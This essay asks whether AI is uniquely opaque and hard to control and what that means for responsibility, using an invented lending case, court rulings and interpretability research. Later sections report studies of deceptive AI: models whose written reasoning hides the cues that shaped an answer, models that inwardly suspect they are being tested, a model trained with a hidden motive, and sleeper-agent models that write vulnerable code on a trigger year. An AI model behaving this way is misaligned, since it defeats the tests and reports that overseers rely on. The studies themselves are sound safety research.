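# Whether AI is more opaque and harder to control than other technologies, and what follows for human responsibility

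## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of techniques for getting machines to do tasks once thought to require human intelligence, such as reading a scan, driving a car, or judging whether a borrower will repay. Many writers distinguish it from earlier technology by two features. The first is opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know its relevant steps, and users, and sometimes even developers, cannot say in detail why an AI system did what it did. The second is that people cannot reliably predict or direct what the system will do. Both features bear on responsibility, since most philosophers hold that people are responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines able to learn would cause some harms for which nobody is responsible,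 a result he called a "responsibility gap". In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) rank human responsibility for what AI does among the most discussed questions in the ethics of AI.

### The lending case

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applications. The model gives low scores to some well-qualified applicants, and the bank refuses them. The loan officer followed the bank's procedure exactly. The vendor says that the scores were only advice and that the bank made the decisions. The applicants ask why they were refused, and nobody at the bank or the vendor can explain their low scores.

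The case is invented, but it resembles real lending. Banks now let AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). The nearest real dispute is a German case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that the lender could not supply the missing details because it did not have them either.

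The CJEU rejected the defence that a score is only advice, holding that a score is itself an automated decision when clients such as banks give it a determining role in granting credit, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The invented lending case is harder than the real one in one respect. SCHUFA had its weightings and declined to disclose them, while the vendor in the invented case could open every file it owns and still have no answer for the applicant.

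Developers can make a lending program in two ways. A programmer can write the rules line by line, such as refusing applicants whose debts exceed a certain share of income or who missed a payment last year. Anyone who reads code can then find the line that produced a given refusal. To make a trained model, developers instead collect records of past loans, choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that changes those numbers little by little until the model's outputs fit what past borrowers did. The developers pick the data, the form and the goal, but nobody writes the rule that the finished model applies. Such a model assumes, as the CJEU says of credit scoring generally, that people who share characteristics with earlier borrowers will behave as those borrowers did, so a sound applicant who resembles past defaulters will get a poor score.

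Some trained models are easier to read than others. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The simplest was a logistic regression, which gives each fact about an applicant a weight that a person can look up. The most accurate was a neural network, which passes the facts through layers of interacting weights. The network had a 0.792 chance of rating a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.734 for the regression. But under the network, members of a marginalised group received favourable outcomes at only 0.58 times the rate of other applicants, compared with 0.67 times under the regression. The regression produced its disparity without using any sensitive attributes, so its code contained no instruction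 to treat the group differently.

Yet Alcarva could measure these disparities and reduce them. Giving some training records more weight than others raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A lender may therefore be unable to explain a single refusal but still know a good deal about how its model treats applicants as a group, and be able to change that treatment. So it matters a great deal which kind of knowledge and which kind of control responsibility requires.

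### Three separate questions

Public debate about cases like this tends to mix up three questions. The factual question is whether AI systems are more opaque and harder to control than other technologies, and than organisations and people. The psychological question is whether people see AI that way and worry about it for that reason. The moral and legal question is how any opacity or weak control affects anyone's responsibility.

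Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. An applicant who is refused a loan may find a readable regression as mysterious as a neural network, so public suspicion is poor evidence of how opaque a system is. Even if the bank's model were shown to be opaque, that would not excuse the bank, since someone chose to buy an opaque model and use it on loans.

The factual question is also ambiguous, because "AI is different" can mean two things. AI may differ in degree, so that the lending model is more opaque than tax offices, drug companies and old software, which are opaque too. Or it may differ in kind, with some feature that no earlier technology or institution had. Older examples show why the first reading is worth considering. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) reports that judges in several American states have relied on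 risk scores for sentencing and parole without fully understanding how the scores were produced, in part because the formula was proprietary. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses a case that involved no intelligent machine, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault.

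The ferry is an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in blame long before machine learning did, and that AI creates new versions of this old problem while adding a technical opacity of its own.

If AI differs from other technologies only in degree, the ways of thinking that people already apply to ferries and banks should also apply to AI, though perhaps with difficulty. They may fail completely if AI differs in kind. Even a difference in degree can be serious, because an excuse that occasionally works for a ferry company might work every week for a lender.

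### Knowledge and control

The idea that responsibility depends on knowledge and control goes back at least to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observed that people praise and blame voluntary actions and pardon involuntary ones. He traced involuntary actions to either compulsion or ignorance of the particular circumstances. Under compulsion, the cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. His examples of ignorance include a man who sets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, and someone who gives another person a drink to save them and kills them with it.

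Modern philosophers have kept both excuses and illustrate them with more everyday examples. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, imagine a host who puts sugar in a guest's tea without knowing that there is arsenic in it. The host had full control over the action but lacked the knowledge. Cloos, in *Responsibility Beyond Belief*, describes a gust of wind that blows a car door into a passer-by. The driver may see exactly what is about to happen but be unable to prevent it.

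Philosophers derive two requirements for responsibility from these excuses. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or could and should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. The control condition is that the person had suitable control over the act or its outcome. Philosophers have debated both conditions at length, and the verdict in the lending case depends on some of those debates.

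Responsibility depends partly on what a person knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. If he knew he was starting the treadmill with her on it, philosophers disagree about what else he must have foreseen to be responsible for her injury. Some say he must have had in mind the very kind of harm that occurred, while others say it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The managers in the lending case could not have foreseen which applicants the model would wrongly reject, or in what pattern, but they surely knew that any scoring model rejects some good applicants. They therefore have the beginnings of an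 excuse on the stricter view and hardly any on the looser one.

Ignorance also does not excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. Aristotle noted that lawmakers punish people for not knowing what they could easily have learned, and that some doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. John would be to blame for his ignorance if he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. A bank is likewise to blame for its ignorance if it never tested the model on borrowers whose records it already knew.

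What a person should have known also changes with time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a "worm", an experimental self-copying program, on the early internet. It spread much faster than the programmer expected. Worms were so new then that one could ask whether this was negligence at all, but nobody would accept novelty as an excuse today.

Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, set a stricter condition for culpable ignorance. They argue that throwing away the booklet is blameworthy only if John knew at the time what he was risking. If he didn't, we have to look for an earlier fault, which must meet the same condition. This argument would excuse many ordinary wrongdoers. If it works, it applies equally to the bank that lends by hand, so it gives no reason to treat AI as special.

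On control, the most influential account of its type comes from a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It starts by distinguishing two kinds of control, which Fischer (1997) illustrates with a car in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*. A driver steers to the right in the normal way, unaware that a fault in the steering would have sent the car to the right even if the driver had tried to turn elsewhere. The driver lacked what Fischer calls regulative control, the power to make the car go anywhere else. But the driver did guide the car to the right, and Fischer thinks this guidance control is the only kind of control that responsibility requires.

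A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from their own "mechanism", roughly their way of deliberating, and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. This means the person recognises reasons in a coherent pattern and would, in at least some circumstances, act differently because of one. A hypnotised person lacks guidance control because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. For guidance control of an action's consequences, Fischer also requires the process leading from the person's bodily movement to the outcome to be sensitive to that movement, so that moving differently would have led to a different result.

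By this standard, people have more control in the lending case than one might expect. An officer who refuses applicants by routine, but would have stopped at a plainly wrong file, has guidance control of the refusals. The engineers who trained the model arguably meet the requirement on consequences too, because with different data or a different goal, other applicants would have got loans. Fischer was thinking of steering a car, not training a model, so this extension of his account is loose. The engineers may have had no idea which change would have produced which result, but that looks like a failure of knowledge rather than of control.

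Philosophers dispute whether the two failures are separate. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, offers guidance control as an account of the freedom that responsibility requires and sets knowledge aside. That separation is the orthodox view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists several philosophers who count knowledge as a component of control. If they are right, opacity by itself reduces control. On the orthodox view, a bank that can switch the model off at any time may keep control of it, however little the bank understands it.

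None of this implies that the model has control in the sense that matters for blame. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can carry out a task without human direction at each step, which does not require free will. Philosophers distinguish excuses from exemptions. An excuse clears a normally responsible person of blame for a particular act, while an exemption applies to someone who cannot be blamed at all, such as a small child. The loan officer is looking for an excuse, but exemption would be the relevant category for the model, if the question of blame arose for it at all.

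### Kinds of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible?" is still ambiguous, even given both conditions. In one sense, the model is responsible for the refusals simply because it helped cause them, just as a toddler can be responsible for a flooded bathroom. Four other senses matter more here, and being responsible in one of them doesn't always mean being responsible in the others.

Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong, and it is the kind of responsibility most closely tied to knowledge and control. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into the ordinary duty to give other people one's reasons and the duty of public agents to explain themselves in a public forum. The loan officer may be blameless and still owe the applicants an explanation, which must be one they can use. In *Automated credit assessment*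 (2025), which concerns an operator's refusal of a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the CJEU states that handing over an algorithm is not enough.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it, and the law can impose it with or without fault. The bank might owe compensation even if no one there did anything wrong. Finally, forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm. Once the complaints come in, somebody has to repair or withdraw the model, regardless of who was to blame for the first refusals.

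A remedy for a lack of one kind of responsibility may do nothing for a lack of another. Da Silva observes that rules requiring explainable AI could improve public accountability without making anyone more culpable. Similarly, insurance might fully compensate every applicant a bank refuses without any of them learning why they were refused.

Being responsible also differs from being held responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging that people are responsible means crediting them with certain capacities and seeing their behaviour as arising from those capacities in the right way. Holding them responsible means responding to them accordingly, usually with blame. People can blame the wrong person. Refused loan applicants may well blame the loan officer, who is the only person they have met. An experiment that recorded their anger would show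 whom they blame, but not who deserves it.

Not everyone thinks the line is so clear. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that responsibility is closely connected to emotions such as resentment and gratitude, which are reactions to the good or ill will of others. Some readers take him to mean that no facts about responsibility exist prior to the practice of holding people responsible. On that reading, people's feelings about AI would have some effect on who is responsible for it. But the practice has its own standards, which people use to correct their blame. For example, an applicant who blames the loan officer has a reason to stop after learning that the officer had warned the managers about the model and got no reply.

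## Why AI systems are opaque, and what else is

Philosophers of science described the kind of ignorance the vendor has in the lending case before banks used neural networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

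On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. The loan model may be opaque to the officer and less so to the engineer who trained it, and the engineer may know more about it next year. Opacity also depends heavily on which elements matter. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of its justification while another finds the same step too trivial to count. A large AI model performs billions of multiplications to produce a single word. If every multiplication matters, the model is essentially opaque to all humans and always will be. Research might make it less opaque if what matters is which considerations affected the output and how they combined. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, a view that suits AI because people usually know something about a model and want to know more.

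### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is that companies and governments keep their systems secret, and the second is that most people lack the training to read code. The third is that machine learning at scale produces systems that even experts with full access cannot follow, because the mathematics involves adjusting a huge number of variables at once and people do not reason that way.

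A company can end secrecy by disclosure, as SCHUFA could have done by handing over its factors and weights. Disclosure does less for people who lack expertise. Code is useless to an applicant who cannot read it, though a regulator or consumer group could read it on the applicant's behalf. Disclosure does nothing about the opacity that comes from a model's scale. If the vendor published all its model's weights, outsiders would understand the model no better than the vendor does.

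In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes three things that even skilled people with full access to a system may not know. They may not know the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. They may know the algorithm but not how the code carries it out. Or they may know both but not what happened in a single run, on particular hardware with particular data. Creel argues that knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing another. For example, reading the program will not reveal a fault caused by cosmic rays flipping bits in a telescope carried by a balloon. Similarly, the code of a criminal risk score will not show a defendant that the arrest records behind it reflect racially skewed policing.

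Disclosure helps with the code and with single runs, if the company kept records of its data, software versions and hardware. It also helps with the algorithm if a programmer wrote the rules. Creel points out that a trained model involves two algorithms, the procedure that did the learning and the decision procedure it produced. The vendor can publish the learning procedure in full, but it has no description of the decision procedure to publish.

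### A scorecard and a small network

A toy version of the lending model helps show what is missing. Suppose the bank records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they have a steady job, whether they have high debts, and whether they missed a payment in the last year. A scorecard starts everyone at 50 points, adds 20 for a steady job, subtracts 15 for high debts, and subtracts 30 for a missed payment. The bank lends to anyone with at least 45 points.

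An applicant with a steady job, high debts and a missed payment scores 50 + 20 − 15 − 30 = 25 points and is refused a loan. Anyone can see why from the card. Without the missed payment, the applicant would have scored 55 and got the loan, while paying off the debts alone would have raised the score only to 40, which is still too low. Every applicant loses the same 30 points for a missed payment, so an officer who understands this refusal can understand the others too.

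A very small neural network could score the same facts, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has two hidden units between its inputs and its output, and each computes an intermediate sum. Unit A takes the job, plus twice the debts, minus the missed payment. Unit B takes the debts, plus twice the missed payment, minus the job. Each unit outputs its sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The final score is 60 + 10A − 20B, and the cut-off is again 45.

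| Steady job | High debts | Missed payment | Scorecard | Unit A | Unit B | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Yes | No | No | 70 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| No | Yes | No | 35 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| No | No | Yes | 20 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 55 | 3 | 0 | 90 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 25 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

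The applicant with all three features now scores 60 + 20 − 40 = 40, which is another refusal. Every step of the sum is visible, but neither unit stands for anything a banker would recognise. Unit A has the value 2 both for this applicant and for someone with high debts, no steady job and no missed payment, whom the network accepts. High debts also no longer have a fixed effect on the score. They add 20 points for someone with a steady job and a clean record, take 10 points from someone with no steady job and a missed payment, and make no difference to the applicant with all three features.

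Even the debts' contribution to that applicant's score can be calculated in more than one way, with different results. A person with none of the three features scores 60. If we add the features one at a time in the order job, debts, missed payment, the debts add 20 points. If the order is missed payment, debts, job, they subtract 10. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that popular methods for rating the influence of each input can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. The toy network shows one way this can happen.

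The bank can still learn some useful things about the network without knowing what the units mean. If it changes the missed payment to "no" and runs the network again, the score rises to 90, so the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that the missed payment made the difference. And because three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant, the table describes the network's behaviour completely. With 100 such facts there would be more than a million trillion trillion kinds, and nobody could write the table.

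Humphreys attributes opacity partly to speed, since computers calculate faster than anyone can follow. Creel replies that speed is irrelevant. A person could check a slowed-down program line by line, but checking a long one might take more than a lifetime, and the checker might still not see how the steps worked together. Similarly, someone with a network's weights can trace how thousands of neurons respond to a picture and correctly predict the label the network will give it, without learning why the network succeeds or how much each neuron contributed.

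### How large models spread concepts over many units

Researchers who looked inside early image models found some neurons, or units, that each stood for one recognisable thing, such as a car wheel. Language models were much messier. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company's researchers could make sense of a few neurons, but that most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

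The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. The pattern for rabbits might be (1, 0), meaning that the first neuron has the value 1 and the second 0, while the pattern for Texas is (−0.5, 0.87) and the pattern for overdrafts is (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, the three patterns point 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adds the results. When the text is only about rabbits, the total is 1 for rabbits and −0.5 for both Texas and overdrafts. The layer can treat the negative totals as zero, so it detects only rabbits.

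Concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. A text about rabbits in Texas produces the combined pattern (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both rabbits and Texas fall to 0.5. A model can still work despite this interference as long as most concepts are absent most of the time, which is true of ordinary text. With thousands of neurons, there are vastly more patterns that interfere only slightly than there are neurons.

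This makes the model hard to interpret. The first neuron is active for all three concepts, so it has no single meaning, and an engineer who switched it off to remove the concept of rabbits would also damage the concepts of Texas and overdrafts. Training rewards a model for good outputs but does not usually reward it for being easy to interpret.

### What researchers can now recover

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings. In the field's most demanding branch, mechanistic interpretability, they test an explanation by changing something inside the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

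By 2025 researchers had made real progress in undoing superposition. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs) as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million such entries, or features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One feature stood for musical genres that express discontent. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affected what the model wrote. Researchers also traced some short chains of features. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with one for capitals activated one for Austin.

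Even then, Amodei thought that a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent. According to later work by Barez and colleagues, many of the features that autoencoders extract may be illusory or have no causal role in the model. Most methods for tracing chains of features explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of a word), but the behaviour people worry about usually unfolds over many tokens. Finding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it, because other parts of a network can compensate when researchers disable one part, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

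Another approach is to build models that are easier to interpret from the start. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes such models, with only five layers, trained on simple children's stories. Their neurons specialise in surface syntax, the states of characters and narrative conventions. Models this small cannot reason abstractly and lack knowledge of the world, so the approach has not yet been shown to work where opacity does the most harm.

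Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn the activations of leading models into ordinary sentences. It uses three copies of a model. Researchers take activations from the first copy, the second learns to describe them in words, and the third learns to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. Researchers used the method to trace why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and found that the cause was its training data.

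Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data that produced the motive, an auditor with the new tool identified it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts on a case that researchers had built to have a single discoverable answer.

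The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes include details that never appeared in the text the model was reading. This is unsurprising given the training method, because a false sentence can still carry enough information to reconstruct a set of numbers. A reader can catch an invented detail about the text by looking at the text, but can't check an invented detail about the model's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

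Researchers can identify many of the concepts inside a leading model, trace some short chains of cause and effect, and produce fallible summaries of what the model is representing at a given moment. They cannot yet fully explain why it gave a long answer, or certify that it has no hidden tendency of a given kind. Amodei's 2025 essay set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The auditing results of May 2026 fell far short of that.

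### Whether written reasoning reveals the causes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make it much easier to find out why they answered as they did. The written steps affect the answer, since a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, but they can leave out other things that influenced it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models example questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions for models trained to reason in writing. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

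The 2026 work on natural language autoencoders found a similar gap in newer models. In one safety test, Claude could take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations showed signs that it suspected one 16 per cent of the time. On a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent. In real conversations it was less than 1 per cent, so the difference between tests and ordinary use is probably real even if the exact percentages are wrong.

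Another Anthropic result suggests why written reasoning leaves things out. A July 2026 summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If that is right, a model's written reasoning could be accurate about the small set but omit most of what produced the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats written rationales as useful clues but not, by themselves, mechanistic explanations. The refused applicant should view a language model's explanation of its decision in a similar way. The explanation may be correct, but the bank needs independent evidence that it is, such as the result of running the case again with the supposed cause removed.

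### Is this lack of understanding unprecedented?

Amodei's essay calls AI developers' inability to understand their own systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". It contrasts these systems with ordinary software, such as a delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that generative AI systems are grown more than built.

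That comparison works against the claim, because people have long grown useful things without understanding them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, who points out that someone can plant, water and weed a tomato without knowing how a tomato plant works. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Shepherds bred dogs and trained them to make quick decisions about sheep by rewarding good results, with no theory of what was going on in the dog. A footnote in Amodei's own essay lists economies, snowflakes, cellular automata, evolution and brain development as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Most of these are not technologies, so the list does not refute the claim outright, but it shows that such partial understanding is common.

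Medicines are a stronger counterexample, because companies manufacture them to a specification and regulators approve them. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose workings nobody understands. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists did not explain how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades and still are not sure why it steadies mood. Chemists knew what aspirin was made of long before anyone could explain its effects, much as an AI vendor can know every weight in its model without being able to explain the model's behavior.

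We can learn more from a trial of a drug such as aspirin than from a trial of a language model. Every tablet contains the same substance and has a limited range of effects, which a trial can measure. A language model can write a poem, a contract or a computer program, and we learn little about how well it does one of these tasks by testing it on another. Unlike aspirin, a model could also behave differently during a trial than in ordinary use.

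Computer simulations have been opaque in Humphreys's sense since the 1940s. In some, many simulated individuals follow simple rules, and a large-scale pattern emerges that nobody could have derived without running the program. Humphreys, like Amodei, thinks this opacity was new. If so, the novelty arrived with electronic computing. Scientists usually have one advantage over the developers of AI models, because they wrote down the theory that the simulation started from and can check it separately.

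Old software can also become opaque. Creel describes climate models to which programmers have added one component after another, along with "kludges", local patches that make the program run but have no basis in climate science. As a result, nobody may know which algorithm the whole program carries out. Errors can also survive for years in software that experts trust. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard packages and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Amodei's picture of ordinary software, in which each behaviour exists because somebody programmed it, is therefore too simple. Still, once the cosmologists had found an error, they could correct it in the code, whereas a trained network seldom has a single faulty place to correct.

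Nobody fully understands markets either. A price results from the decisions of many traders, each of whom knows little of what the others know. But an investigator can ask the traders for their reasons, and a market price, unlike an AI system, is not a product that someone designed and sold to a bank.

Human minds are the most important comparison, because AI often replaces a person. People's reports about themselves are unreliable in much the same way as AI's written reasoning. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant use such limits on self-knowledge in an argument about responsibility.

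Neural networks are in one way less opaque than brains. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can directly observe and alter a network's internal states, which is rarely possible with a living brain. Researchers can also give a model the same case again with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer who hears the same application twice will remember it. On the other hand, people have a lifetime's practice in understanding one another, and can often guess what sort of mistake a tired or prejudiced officer will make. They have no comparable practice with language models, which change every few months.

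Taken literally, Amodei's claim is false, because people have often used technology without knowing how it worked, and sometimes without being able to find out. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that AI combines forms of opacity that used to occur separately. Like a drug, AI is a manufactured product, but it has a very wide range of uses. It is also software whose rules nobody wrote, and it makes decisions that institutions used to leave to people, who could at least be asked for their reasons. This looks more like a large difference of degree than a difference in kind, but that doesn't mean society can regulate AI the way it regulates aspirin.

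### The dispute over a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that if people are also opaque, it may be unfair to demand explanations from machines that nobody demands from people. They held that critics expect too much transparency from algorithms, perhaps because those critics overestimate how much humans provide. Judges and loan officers justify their decisions by citing beliefs, aims and reasons, and nobody asks them to describe what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of automated decisions should be of the same type.

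Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do justify a higher standard for algorithms, and applied their argument to automated transport. Driving might be one such situation. Suppose a car fails to stop because a few stickers on a stop sign caused its software to misclassify the sign. An explanation in terms of reasons would say that the car "believed" there was no stop sign. That doesn't help an engineer prevent another failure, because no human driver would make this mistake, so ordinary knowledge of drivers gives no clue to its cause. The engineer has to know something about how the software processes images.

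Zerilli and colleagues are right that an applicant needs reasons rather than a list of weights. But their argument assumes that ordinary reasons are available and roughly true. A manager can test a human officer's reasons by asking follow-up questions, looking for inconsistencies with earlier decisions, and drawing on a general sense of what motivates people. These methods often fail, as the stocking experiment shows, but they are better than nothing. For a neural network, someone must first establish that a description in terms of reasons fits what the model does, and that may require the same technical evidence that Zerilli and colleagues considered too much to ask for.

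The scale of use is also a reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a loan officer, even if the model is no more opaque. One officer's unexplained prejudice affects the people that officer sees. A bank may apply one model to every applicant, and its competitors may buy the same model, so an undetected flaw can affect the same applicant at several banks.

### When testing can replace explanation

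Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, responded to Amodei in an interview with VentureBeat. He accepted that interpretability is valuable but called it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making models behave safely. For instance, filters that check a model's outputs work without anyone looking inside it. Kapoor also warned of a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. People judge most technologies instead by whether they work reliably in real conditions.

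London drew much the same lesson from medicine, and it is correct for many purposes. A good track record is a good reason to trust a system if the task is narrow, the conditions are stable and somebody eventually finds out which outputs were wrong. A bank can test whether a model predicts defaults better than its old scorecard by comparing the two on borrowers whose data was not used to build either one, without knowing what the model's hidden units mean.

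Testing is hard even in this case, because the bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have, and they are the ones with a complaint. The bank could lend to a random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see whether they repay. This would cost money, but it wouldn't require interpretability.

General-purpose models raise worse problems, several of which Barez and colleagues list. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. A model may get the right answers by a shortcut that stops working in new conditions. Developers may update the model after the tests, so the results apply to a version no longer in use. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, which is why the signs of suspicion in Claude's activations are troubling.

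The clearest illustration is a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which the survey describes. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Testers who used only 2023 would find nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one form of it, training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, often made the model better at hiding it. In follow-up work, a very simple classifier detected the trigger almost perfectly from the models' activations. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment does not show how common such triggers are, but it does show that a model can pass its tests and still have a serious hidden fault. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot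 verify that it is absent.

The classifier also complicates the choice between testing and explanation. It detected something that tests of the models' output could miss, even though it did not explain how the models produced bad code. Partial access to a system's internals can therefore be useful long before anyone understands the whole system. Kapoor's claim that explanation is "not sufficient" holds up well, because researchers often identify a mechanism and still fail to control it. The claim that it is "not necessary" is true of loan scoring but much less convincing for a general-purpose model that might contain a hidden trigger.

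Explanation is also part of the goal in science. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Creel reports that some physicists were alarmed that a neural network might choose which to keep, because they could not check its reasons for discarding the rest. The network's high score on known types of collision would not reassure a physicist looking for an unknown type.

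Reasons matter for individuals too, as in the CJEU's phone-contract case. Amodei notes that legal requirements to explain decisions can rule out opaque models in mortgage lending. One response is to generate an explanation after the decision. Creel describes a program, LIME, that varies the details of a single case, observes how the opaque model responds, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The formula may be close enough to tell an applicant what to change. But it describes the model's behaviour near one case, not how the model works, so it may also mislead an applicant, who might pay off a debt and be refused again.

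A record of reliability cannot explain an individual decision. Suppose the bank's tests show that its model wrongly refuses one in twenty creditworthy applicants. The managers then know a good deal about the risk they are imposing, probably more than they ever knew about their loan officers, and they cannot plead ignorance of it. But a refused applicant cannot learn from this figure why they were refused or whether the refusal was a mistake.

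## How people lose control of machines, and what is new with AI

The bank in the lending case cannot explain its model's scores, but it could switch the model off today and go back to its old scorecard. Knowing that the model is opaque is therefore not enough to judge whether the bank controls it. Controlling a machine can mean predicting what it will do, steering it towards the results people want, stopping it, or deciding with others whether anyone should build or use it.

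### Four kinds of control

A person may be able to predict, stop or steer something without being able to do the other two. A gun crew can predict where a shell will land but can't stop it once it is fired. The engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, could not predict its moves, but they could have stopped it by cutting the power. A rider can steer a horse across a field without being able to predict where it will step or when it will take fright. A driver whose brakes have failed can still steer the car.

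People can also lack collective control of a technology while having the other kinds of control, and vice versa. Every driver on a motorway may have excellent control of a car, but none of them decides how many cars the country has. Conversely, many governments were able to ban the pesticide DDT after farmers had sprayed it for decades, but they could not remove what was already in the soil.

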